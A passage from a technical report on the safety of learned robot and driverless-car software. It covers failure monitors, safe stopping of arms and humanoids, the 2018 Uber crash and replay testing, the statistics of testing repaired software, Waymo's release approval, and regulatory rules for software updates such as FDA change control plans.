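In simulated tests of this kind, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A monitor that only counted seconds would therefore appear to detect failures perfectly. The SAFE comparison avoided this problem by cutting all simulated runs of a task to the same length.

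Both later groups tested logpZO, FAIL-Detect's best-performing score, on their own tasks. In Römer and colleagues' tests, it reached 69 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for FIPER. In SAFE's real-arm tests, it had a ROC-AUC of 52 per cent on new tasks. Each group's own monitor scored higher than logpZO, so an independent comparison on the same robots would be more useful than another group's favourable test of its own monitor.

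### Other monitors

Other monitors use signals that are easier to compute, or more direct evidence that a task is going wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes Sentinel, a 2024 monitor that combines two checks. The first compares consecutive action chunks, which overlap because the arm carries out only part of each before the policy plans again. If the overlapping parts don't match, the policy keeps changing its plan, and the arm may hit something. The second check uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. This could catch an arm that carries nothing to the shelf, which the first check would miss.

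Both checks have drawbacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the consistency check needed 256 sampled chunks and took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO. Römer and colleagues object that a vision-language model can detect an error only once it is visible.

*ActProbe* (2026) reports that two simple measurements of the policy's output are enough to anticipate failures: how much consecutive action chunks disagree, and how large the movements are. Movement size may help identify a frozen arm. A smooth reach to the wrong place could look normal on both measurements, so the approach seems best suited to policies that become erratic before they fail.

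Several more monitors appeared in 2026. *VLA-FAIL* deals with models adapted to particular tasks, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* searches recorded runs for signs of failure. *Progress Probes* proposes a lightweight monitor for VLAs. *ReAP* aims to predict the risk of an action instead of recognising a failure in the images. If that works reliably, it would address FAIL-Detect's main weakness, because the arm could stop before it dropped the hammer.

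### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot can then do something safer. The simplest response is to hold still with the motors on. This suits an arm carrying a full pan, and the arm can resume its task if the alarm was false. Holding still is wrong if the arm has trapped somebody's hand. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the standard for industrial robots distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away, and sets limits on force and pressure.

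The arm can also retreat, either by reversing its last few movements or by following a path that engineers have checked in advance. The failing policy should not choose the path. Backing away can do damage too, for example if the gripper is still holding a drawer handle.

Asking a person is the most flexible response, but false alarms take up a lot of that person's time. If a policy succeeds on 90 per cent of its runs and FIPER performs at its average rates, then in 1,000 runs the monitor will catch 91 of the 100 failures and also flag 315 of the 900 successes. More than three in four of the 406 alarms will be false. At one minute each, the alarms will take nearly seven hours to check, and a person who finds nothing wrong three times out of four may start to dismiss alarms without checking them. Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar overload during the San Francisco power cut.

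The most drastic response is to cut power to the motors. On most industrial arms this also applies brakes at the joints, so the arm stops and stays where it is. The brakes can keep a person's hand trapped, so workers need a way to release them. The emergency stop button must work every time, so it must not depend on a learned monitor. A monitor that misses 9 per cent of failures may prevent many minor accidents, such as spills, but it is not reliable enough to protect a person standing next to the arm.

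The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, treats normal, operational and emergency stops separately. A table in ISO (2025) matches the standard's clauses to European machinery law. Under that law, a normal stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power. An operational stop leaves the power on while the control system checks that the machine stays still. IBF Solutions notes that the new edition calls for a safety function for the normal stop as well as for the emergency stop. An operational stop is the best response to an alarm from a monitor, because many alarms will be false and the arm can resume quickly after one.

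### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting power to the motors while the robot is walking makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. If a 1.8-metre robot topples like a stiff pole, its head hits the floor at about 16 mph. Amazon's delivery drones had the same problem in Oregon when their motors stopped in mid-air.

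A safer sequence is to stop walking, crouch or kneel, and then cut the power. But this depends on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed. If a monitor detects that the robot's hands are doing something wrong, the legs can probably still bring it down gently. If the legs are thrashing, there may be no way to bring it down gently, and people are safe only if they are out of reach. Designers can make a controlled stop more likely by running the crouch on a separate, simpler controller with its own sensors, so that one bad update can't disable both walking and stopping.

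Existing standards do not fully cover industrial robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and that the standard for service robots does not apply in factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or anything else. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, so its requirements can still change.

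Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the standards work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so a final text is unlikely before mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Factories that install humanoids before the text is final have to work out for themselves what a safe stop is.

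A published standard would also need tests that manufacturers can repeat. According to The Robot Report, a study group of the engineering association IEEE has called for measures of stability, ways to test them, and standards for how a robot should behave when it falls. Without an agreed measure, a buyer can't compare two makers' claims that their robots stop safely.

### A humanoid that thrashed in the air

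A video that spread in July 2025 showed a Unitree H1, a Chinese-made humanoid, flailing its arms and legs while hanging from a crane. According to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, the crane collapsed, equipment was damaged and the robot narrowly missed the technicians.

The owner of a humanoid robot, who posted a video of it thrashing, blamed human error. He said his team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", according to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. Nobody has independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

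The explanation is plausible because a policy that has learned to balance on a floor relies on the ground to push back when it moves the legs. In the air, those movements don't steady the robot, so the policy may keep making larger ones. This can happen without any broken component. A conventional software safeguard could avoid it by preventing the walking policy from starting unless sensors in the feet detect the robot's weight.

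The explanation came from the robot's owner, not Unitree. Two months earlier, another video had shown what looked like an H1 lashing out in a Chinese factory. TechSpot reported that Unitree had not commented on whether the video was genuine or what had caused the malfunction. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, the engineers switched the robot off before it hurt anyone. The robot was hanging from a frame, so cutting the power could not drop it on them.

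Humanoid robots malfunctioned in August 2026 during preparations for two robotics events in Beijing. Some lost control and hit barriers, and others broke at the waist, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026).

A Digit robot made by the American company Agility Robotics collapsed while stacking boxes at a trade show. According to Boston Dynamics, a rival robot maker, Agility shared the video of the fall itself. After the video spread, Agility told the Associated Press that some viewers were wrong to suggest Digit had shut itself down because of the nature of the work. The statement did little to explain why the robot fell.

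It is unclear whether any maker has formally recalled a humanoid. Zoox gave dated accounts of its faults under American vehicle recall rules, but those rules do not cover a walking robot in a factory. A maker could therefore fix a robot's balance software without publishing a similar account of what went wrong or which robots had the fault.

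## Testing a repaired system before it returns

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber later ran a revised version of its software on data from the crash and reported that the car would have braked in time. This kind of replay test, which runs new software on recordings of a past event, is often the first evidence that a repair works. But it covers only one event, and a robot that returns to work will meet thousands of others.

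### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own ADS, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The pedestrian was crossing at night, away from any crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

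| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
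| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software could not predict the woman's path. The software normally predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it stopped using the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's type. As the woman walked steadily towards the car's lane, the software repeatedly reclassified her and each time treated her as a new object. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

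By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the woman. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Even after the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

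Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and this probably mattered as much as the delay. By a rough calculation, a car braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Under the higher limit Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. That left the operator as the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and said Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

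Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber tested a September 2018 version on the Tempe crash, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it.

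Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018. It drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph instead of 45, with two employees in each car. Braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of that at 45, so the lower speed gave a good deal of protection if the repair was faulty, but it also limited what Uber could learn. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That is reassuring only for speeds up to 25 mph, because a faster car has to react to objects further away, where its sensors give less detail.

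### What a replay can prove

The recording matches what the car's sensors would have picked up until the point where the new software would have acted differently. A replay can therefore show whether the software now recognises the pedestrian, how early, and what it decides to do. Once the car would have braked, the recording no longer matches, because it comes from a car that kept going. To find out what happens next, engineers need a simulator that calculates the car's new position, what its sensors would pick up from there, and how other people would respond.

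In the Tempe case, this limitation hardly matters. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 260 feet from the pedestrian. It could have stopped within that distance using about a third of the braking force Uber allowed, whether she walked on, hesitated or stood still. If the new software had started to brake only 1.5 seconds before impact, the outcome would have depended on what she did next, which a recording can't show.

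It is unclear exactly what Uber simulated. The NTSB's technical report describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, while its final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the pedestrian's known positions. Using known positions would have skipped much of the task the original software failed at, which was interpreting the sensor data. Uber ran the test itself, and neither report mentions an independent check.

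To examine whether its own emergency braking would have prevented the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk, with different speeds and angles. According to the NTSB, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Varying the scene is useful because it can expose software that copes with only one exact sequence of events. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successes, the car slowed just enough for her to walk clear. A real person may freeze on seeing a car approach, and the video shows she looked towards the car about a second before it hit her.

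Failing a replay of the recorded fault is strong evidence that a repair doesn't work, but passing is much weaker evidence that it does, because the engineers had the recording while they were writing the repair.

### How many clean encounters are enough

To make a claim about future encounters, engineers need to test many of them. Suppose that a repaired robot still fails in a proportion *p* of the encounters that matter, such as meetings with a stopped school bus. If encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a robot with an unacceptable failure rate would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

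(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,995 encounters after rounding up. When the failure rate *p* is small, dividing three by *p* gives a good approximation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
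| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a clean run of this length would happen at most one time in 20. People often misread it as the chance that the repair works.

The test also fails many good repairs. A robot that fails once in 2,000 encounters has half the target failure rate, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a failure. Even one that fails once in 10,000 passes only about three times in four. Engineers can plan a longer test that allows one failure, which takes about 4,700 encounters. But they can't correct the software after a failure and keep adding to the same total, because the earlier encounters tested a different program.

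Uber's record before the crash shows that even a large number of trips can prove little. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in its records involved hitting a pedestrian. By the formula, 50,000 trips without a pedestrian collision rule out only a rate of such collisions higher than about one in 16,700 trips. The record also reflects the combined performance of the car and its operator, since an operator who took over in time would have kept the software's mistake from causing a crash.

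### Road deaths and 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and treated each mile as one trial, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Dividing 2.9957 by 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

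In a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. At the time, the most any developer had driven autonomously was about 1.3 million miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec. Waymo's cars have since passed 200 million miles, so the distance needed no longer looks impossible. But those miles cover many versions of the software, and the report's calculation applies to a single version.

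Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, stated this assumption in a message that Jones (2025) quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. The argument depends on "invariance in a system and the way it is used", including the environment and the pattern of driving. If, for example, a fleet drove four million miles a week and got new software every six weeks, each version would drive 24 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance needed.

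The encounters must also be independent. Three thousand passes of the same parked bus on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to 3,000. If encounters come in groups of ten that always turn out the same way, 3,000 of them count as only 300, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes came in clusters like these.

Finally, the tests must resemble the work the robot will do. A fault might appear only in rain, in one in 50 rainy encounters. If it rains during 5 per cent of encounters, the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but a company that tests only in dry weather could run a million encounters without finding the fault. Tests of a repaired robot should include plenty of encounters in the conditions in which it failed before.

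Wildavsky's objection to demanding proof in advance applies here too, but less strongly than it does to a first release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that driverless cars may improve faster, and so save more lives overall, if they reach the road early, though public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. But when a car is waiting to return after a known fault, the operator can usually keep the rest of the service running while it collects more evidence about that fault.

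### When a repair changes everything else

Engineers have long used reliability-growth models to estimate how dependable a program becomes as they correct it. In one of the simplest, the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, a program starts with *N* faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate *φ*, and engineers remove one fault after every failure. After *i* repairs, the failure rate is *φ*(*N* − *i*). With ten faults that each cause one failure per 10,000 hours, the program fails about once every 1,000 hours at first and once every 2,500 hours after six repairs.

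Later models account for repairs that introduce new faults. If each repair adds half a new fault on average, the program needs twice as many repairs to reach the same reliability, and if each adds a whole one, it never improves. This risk applies to ordinary code as well as retrained models. The school-bus violations and the crashes of Amazon's drones both followed software updates, and the published accounts don't show that retraining caused either.

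These models fit learned software poorly because a neural network stores all its skills in the same set of numbers, called weights, and retraining adjusts them together. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a network trained only on a new task can lose the ability to do an old one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Training a model to correct its prediction for one scene can change its predictions for others, as a simple linear model shows. The model describes a scene as a list of features *x*, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results. If the prediction for a new scene *x′* needs to change by an amount *e*, the usual training step adds a multiple of *x′* to the weights. The prediction for an old scene *x* then changes by *e*(*x′*·*x*)/(*x′*·*x′*), where the dot product *x′*·*x* measures how much the two scenes have in common. The old prediction stays the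 same only if this dot product is zero.

Suppose a model gives a hesitant driver an 80 per cent chance of pulling out, when the right figure is 20 per cent, and correctly gives a bold driver 90 per cent. Suppose also that the two scenes have an overlap of 0.7, where a scene's overlap with itself is 1. Lowering the hesitant driver's figure by 60 points then also lowers the bold driver's by 42, to 48 per cent, so the car now expects a bold driver to wait about half the time.

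Large networks are more flexible than this and can learn to tell the two drivers apart. Engineers help by mixing old examples into the new training data, which works fairly well for the skills those examples cover. They have to test the other skills again to find out what happened to them.

An average score can hide new errors introduced by a repair. Suppose the old software handles 950 out of 1,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new software handles 960. The new version may have fixed 10 errors and introduced none, or fixed 40 and introduced 30. Engineers should review the scenes that only the old version handled correctly.

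Robot models can also get worse when a developer expects them to improve. In simulated tests reported in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), a small version of a robot model called Octo put a spoon on a towel in 38.6 per cent of attempts, while the larger version did so in 8.4 per cent. The larger version also put an aubergine in a basket less often, in 40 per cent of attempts compared with 56.4 per cent. These figures compare two sizes of one model, so they don't measure forgetting. But a company that replaced the small version with the larger one would have made its robots much worse at both tasks, and would have found out only by testing each one.

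Evidence from earlier versions still has some value. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo, their employer, decides whether to approve new software. Waymo combines tests of the new version with data from older versions whose behavior is still relevant. The older data deserves more or less confidence depending partly on how much has changed, but the paper gives no formula for this.

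One reasonable method is to run the old and repaired versions on the same recorded encounters and compare their decisions. If they choose the same action in 99 per cent of encounters, the old safety record is good evidence for those encounters, and engineers can concentrate on the 1 per cent where the versions differ. Retraining may change far more of the decisions, and then most of the old evidence no longer applies.

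### Comparing an old policy with a new one

Such comparisons are slow with robot arms because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt, so researchers often run only ten to 60 trials. If the result is unclear, they are tempted to run a few more and check again, but each check adds another chance of mistaking random variation for a real difference. With a standard test, the chance of wrongly finding a difference rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent if the researcher checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result.

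Snyder and colleagues' STEP method lets researchers check after every pair of trials whether the new policy is better. They first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly calling the new policy better, usually 5 per cent. The method spreads that risk evenly over the trials, so a maximum of 500 allows 0.01 percentage points at each step. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which combinations of successes would be rare enough, if the new policy were no better, to justify stopping. The researchers stop when they reach one of these combinations. If they reach the maximum number of trials without doing so, the result is undecided.

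| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run with each | Trials STEP needed with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with clutter more or less often | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different models | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
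| Spoon on towel, simulated, large or small Octo | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Aubergine in basket, simulated, large or small Octo | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated, large or small Octo | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges reflect different choices of the maximum. The risk of a false result was 5 per cent in each test on a real robot. It was 1 per cent in each simulated test, and at most 3 per cent across all three simulated tasks.

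For those three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials with each model, while two existing methods that also allow repeated checks needed 554 and 578, a reduction of up to 32 per cent. Most of the reduction came from stacking cubes, where success was very rare. For folding the towel, all three methods needed about 20 trials, less than half of the 50 the researchers ran.

The undecided results matter more for repairs. In 100 trials with each model, success rates of 76 and 68 per cent were not enough to establish that the first model was better. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if those were the true rates, a test would need to allow up to about 500 trials with each model to give a confident answer. An undecided result also doesn't mean that the two models are equally good.

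A company that repairs a robot needs to know whether the robot's old skills have got worse, and small losses take many trials to detect. Suppose retraining lowers the success rate of one skill from 90 to 88 per cent. By a standard calculation, a test that detects this drop four times out of five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, needs about 3,000 trials with each version. At two minutes a trial, that is 200 hours of testing for one skill. A company that tests 50 skills with the same 5 per cent risk for each should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing has changed.

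### How Waymo approves a release

Driverless-car companies divide testing among several methods. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as the three basic types. Simulation costs little enough to repeat thousands of times. A closed course tests real sensors, brakes and tyres but produces few unexpected events. Public roads add real unexpected events, but nobody controls the order in which they occur.

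In 2025 Favarò and colleagues set out twelve criteria that Waymo considers for each release. Several deal directly with the problems that a repair can cause:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Staged conflicts that other road users start, with results compared to a model of an attentive human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, including any regression from earlier releases |
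| Impeded progress | How often and for how long cars stop where they shouldn't or get stranded |
| Road rules | Violations per mile or correct responses per encounter |
| High-severity events | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones come to light |
| Known bugs | The worst plausible result of each bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, with the option to suspend some or all of it |

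The specialists in charge of each method write a report on the release. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but according to the paper, a single event has blocked a whole release.

Approval also comes with limits. The board can exclude certain weather or roads from operation, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide that mileage between cities, and send the software to a few cars before the rest. Staff then check whether the cars perform as the tests predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already described this step.

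This process is sensible, but outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. The paper leaves out the targets for the twelve criteria, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. It also omits how often the checks find a regression. Three months after the paper appeared, Waymo released software that made some of its cars pass stopped school buses, even though Waymo's criteria included correct responses per encounter.

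Waymo explains why it trusts the process in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the repaired car stops for school buses", into narrower claims about the car's sensors, its predictions and its response to uncertainty, each of which needs evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to make a safety case, have it assessed independently, and revise it when the product or its use changes, but it sets no pass mark of its own.

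A safety case is useful for repairs because it shows which claims a change affects. If engineers retrain the prediction model, every argument that relies on its predictions needs new evidence, but they can keep the evidence about the brakes. However, a safety case can become a way to defend a decision already made. Waymo tries to prevent this by having specialists who did not develop the safety methods write the case and another independent reviewer check it, though all of them work for Waymo.

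### Staged release and rollback

Sending new software to a few cars first is a good way to catch common faults. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and 5 per cent of its cars have the new version. Those cars meet 100 buses. If the new version fails at one bus in ten, somebody will almost certainly notice within the week. If it fails at one in 1,000, the chance of any failure that week is under 10 per cent. A company that waits a week at each stage will probably send a fault this rare to the whole fleet.

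Staging can still limit the harm from a rare fault if engineers watch for near misses as well as failures. A car that starts to move towards a bus and then stops has not broken the law, but it may have the same fault as a car that does break it. Near misses are often much more common than violations, so they appear earlier.

When a new version is faulty, the quickest remedy may be a rollback, which means reinstalling the previous version. The company already knows how that version behaves. But a rollback also brings back every defect that the new version corrected, and the old software may no longer work with updated maps or sensors. Waymo wrote a hotfix for its school-bus fault. Going back to the software from before August might have been faster, but it would have undone any other improvements made since.

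### Can testing find rare faults?

A serious objection is that the most dangerous faults may appear only once in tens of millions of miles, so no company can drive far enough to show that a repair has removed them, especially if it changes the software every few weeks.

Engineers say they can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how such results can be used to estimate overall risk. For each scenario within the scope of operation, engineers multiply how often it occurs by the chance that it leads to a crash and by the severity of that crash, then add up the results.

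Simulating a rare situation can save a lot of driving. Suppose that a car ahead throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path once in ten million miles, and that the repaired software passes 3,000 varied simulations of this event without a failure. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such events, or less than once per ten billion miles. Showing the same by ordinary driving would take about 30 billion miles.

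Simulation can reduce real-world testing only if the simulator is accurate, and checking its accuracy requires real tests. If engineers run 299 scenarios both on a closed course and in simulation, and the results always match, they can conclude only that mismatches occur in fewer than 1 in 100. A simulator that might wrongly pass 1 run in 100 can't support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however many times they run it. The estimate of how often the situation occurs matters just as much. Cruise's own estimate of how often a crash like the one in San Francisco would recur was a range whose upper end was ten times its lower end.

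Some faults seem rare only because nobody has tested for them. Uber had not designed its software to expect jaywalkers, although its operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. Trainee operators learned to look out for jaywalkers on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. A few dozen night runs with the same dummies, some pushing bicycles, could have revealed the problem before anyone died.

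The objection holds for situations that nobody thought to list. Engineers can estimate how often these will occur. If they have recorded 10,000 dangerous encounters and 20 were each the only one of their kind, roughly 20 in 10,000 future dangerous encounters, or one in 500, will be of a kind they have never seen. This estimate, which statisticians call Good–Turing, works only while the roads and traffic stay much the same. Engineers also can't learn from it what the missing situations are or how badly the car will handle them.

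In those situations, a mileage cap gives some protection, much as halving Cruise's fleet did, because it exposes the public to unknown faults less often. A fault that appears once in 50 million miles will occur about every four years in a fleet that drives one million miles a month. At 20 million miles a month, it will occur every two and a half months, which may be less time than the engineers need to repair it.

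## Legal rules for changing a robot's software after approval

Even a thoroughly tested repair may need a regulator's permission before a company can install it. Under American vehicle law, Zoox and Waymo could update their cars first and file recalls afterwards, while Amazon had to wait for the FAA before its repaired drones could carry parcels again. Other rules combine the two approaches:

| Rules | Who can order withdrawal | Does a repair need prior approval? | Evidence for returning to use | Monitoring afterwards |
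|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though most recalls are voluntary | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | The tests in the plan, or a new submission | The maker tracks performance and reports serious injuries |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | Mainly for safety functions that need an outside assessor | The maker's risk assessment, plus the assessor's approval where the law requires one | The machine logs versions of its safety software for five years |
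| EU AI Act, for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2028 | National market surveillance authorities | A substantial modification needs a new assessment, unless the provider defined it in advance | The new assessment | The provider follows a monitoring plan and reports serious incidents within 15 days, or ten after a death |
| UN vehicle regulations, where countries apply them | The national authority can withdraw its approval; national law governs recalls | Yes, if the update affects something the authority approved | Proof that the vehicle still complies; for automated driving, a safety case | The maker monitors and reports on automated driving continuously |
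| Chinese road vehicles | The State Administration for Market Regulation | Makers file updates in advance and need approval to change automated driving | Test results, and a recall plan if the update corrects a defect | The maker sends interim and final reports on a recall |

### Plans that FDA authorises in advance

The FDA regulates surgical robots as medical devices. A maker normally needs a new authorisation for any software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For most surgical robots this means a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions.

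A manufacturer usually needs no new submission for a correction that only restores the software to the specification the FDA cleared. This exception is easy to apply when the correction fixes a mistyped line of code. It is harder to apply to a learned model, because retraining that corrects one behaviour can alter others, and the manufacturer then can't easily show that it has only restored the cleared specification.

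Congress created another route in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes certain future changes and how it will test them, and FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can make those changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for AI software should contain. This guidance, which FDA reissued in August 2025, isn't binding. Once FDA authorises a plan, however, the maker must implement the changes exactly as the plan prescribes, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

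A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a small number of changes that are specific enough to test and that keep the device within its intended use. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Combinations matter because a change can interact with other parts of the software. Waymo's cars, for example, began passing school buses when a new prediction method interacted with an old rule.

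Most of the protection comes from the protocol, in which the maker sets the pass marks before it retrains the model so that it can't pick a convenient test after seeing the results. The maker must keep test data separate from training data, and should generally collect the two at different sites. If the software controls hardware, the maker should also test how the change affects it.

FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a maker compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a loss of one percentage point each time. A device that started at 95 per cent accuracy could then fall to 85 per cent after ten updates without failing a test.

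If a new version fails testing and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and drop the change. It may test again if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a broken test camera. Retesting is reasonable in that case, but it gives a bad version another chance to pass. A test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad versions will pass nearly 10 per cent of them if each gets two independent attempts.

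After the release, the maker should tell users what has changed and watch for injuries and loss of performance. FDA gives rollback little attention. In an appendix, it asks makers whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version, "if applicable". Makers of robots that touch patients should be required to have such criteria or a plan.

A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

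### Three changes to an imaginary surgical robot

In a hypothetical case, a robot holds the camera during keyhole surgery and uses a learned model to follow the tips of the surgeon's instruments. Surgeons report that it loses track of the tips when smoke from burnt tissue fills the view. The FDA has authorised the robot with a plan that lets the maker retrain the tracking model on new video from the same type of camera.

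Under the protocol, the maker must test each retrained model on 200 recorded operations from hospitals that supplied no training video. In smoke, the model must lose track of the instruments at most half as often as the original did. In clear views, its average error must be no more than half a millimetre greater than that of the original or the latest version. On a test bench, the arm must still stop within its original distance. The new model passes every test, so the maker can install it, revise the instructions and inform the hospitals without a new 510(k).

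The engineers then decide that the arm should also move twice as fast, so that it can catch up when the smoke clears. The plan doesn't cover speed, and a faster arm could injure a patient in ways that the agreed tests don't measure. The maker therefore needs to make a new submission, even if the extra speed solves the problem better than retraining did.

A maker may also need a new submission if it changes the test in its plan. Suppose the protocol requires two surgeons to mark the correct position of the instruments in every test video, but the maker uses a labelling program instead because the surgeons are slow. The retraining is on FDA's list, but the maker hasn't followed the protocol. In a similar FDA example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings would need a new submission because it had to judge the retrained model against a different reference standard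 from the one in its plan. The rule is justified because agreeing on a test in advance gives no protection if the maker can replace it later.

### Who uses these plans

At least one surgical robot, Moon Surgical's Maestro, has an authorised plan. Maestro holds the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery, and its ScoPilot feature moves the camera to follow the surgeon's instruments, according to Medical Device Developments' *FDA approves AI advancements in Moon Surgical's Maestro system*. FDA stated in its clearance letter that it had reviewed and cleared the plan. Moon Surgical (2025) announced the clearance on 2 July 2025 and described the plan as a way to develop ScoPilot further. It is unclear whether the company has released a new version under the plan.

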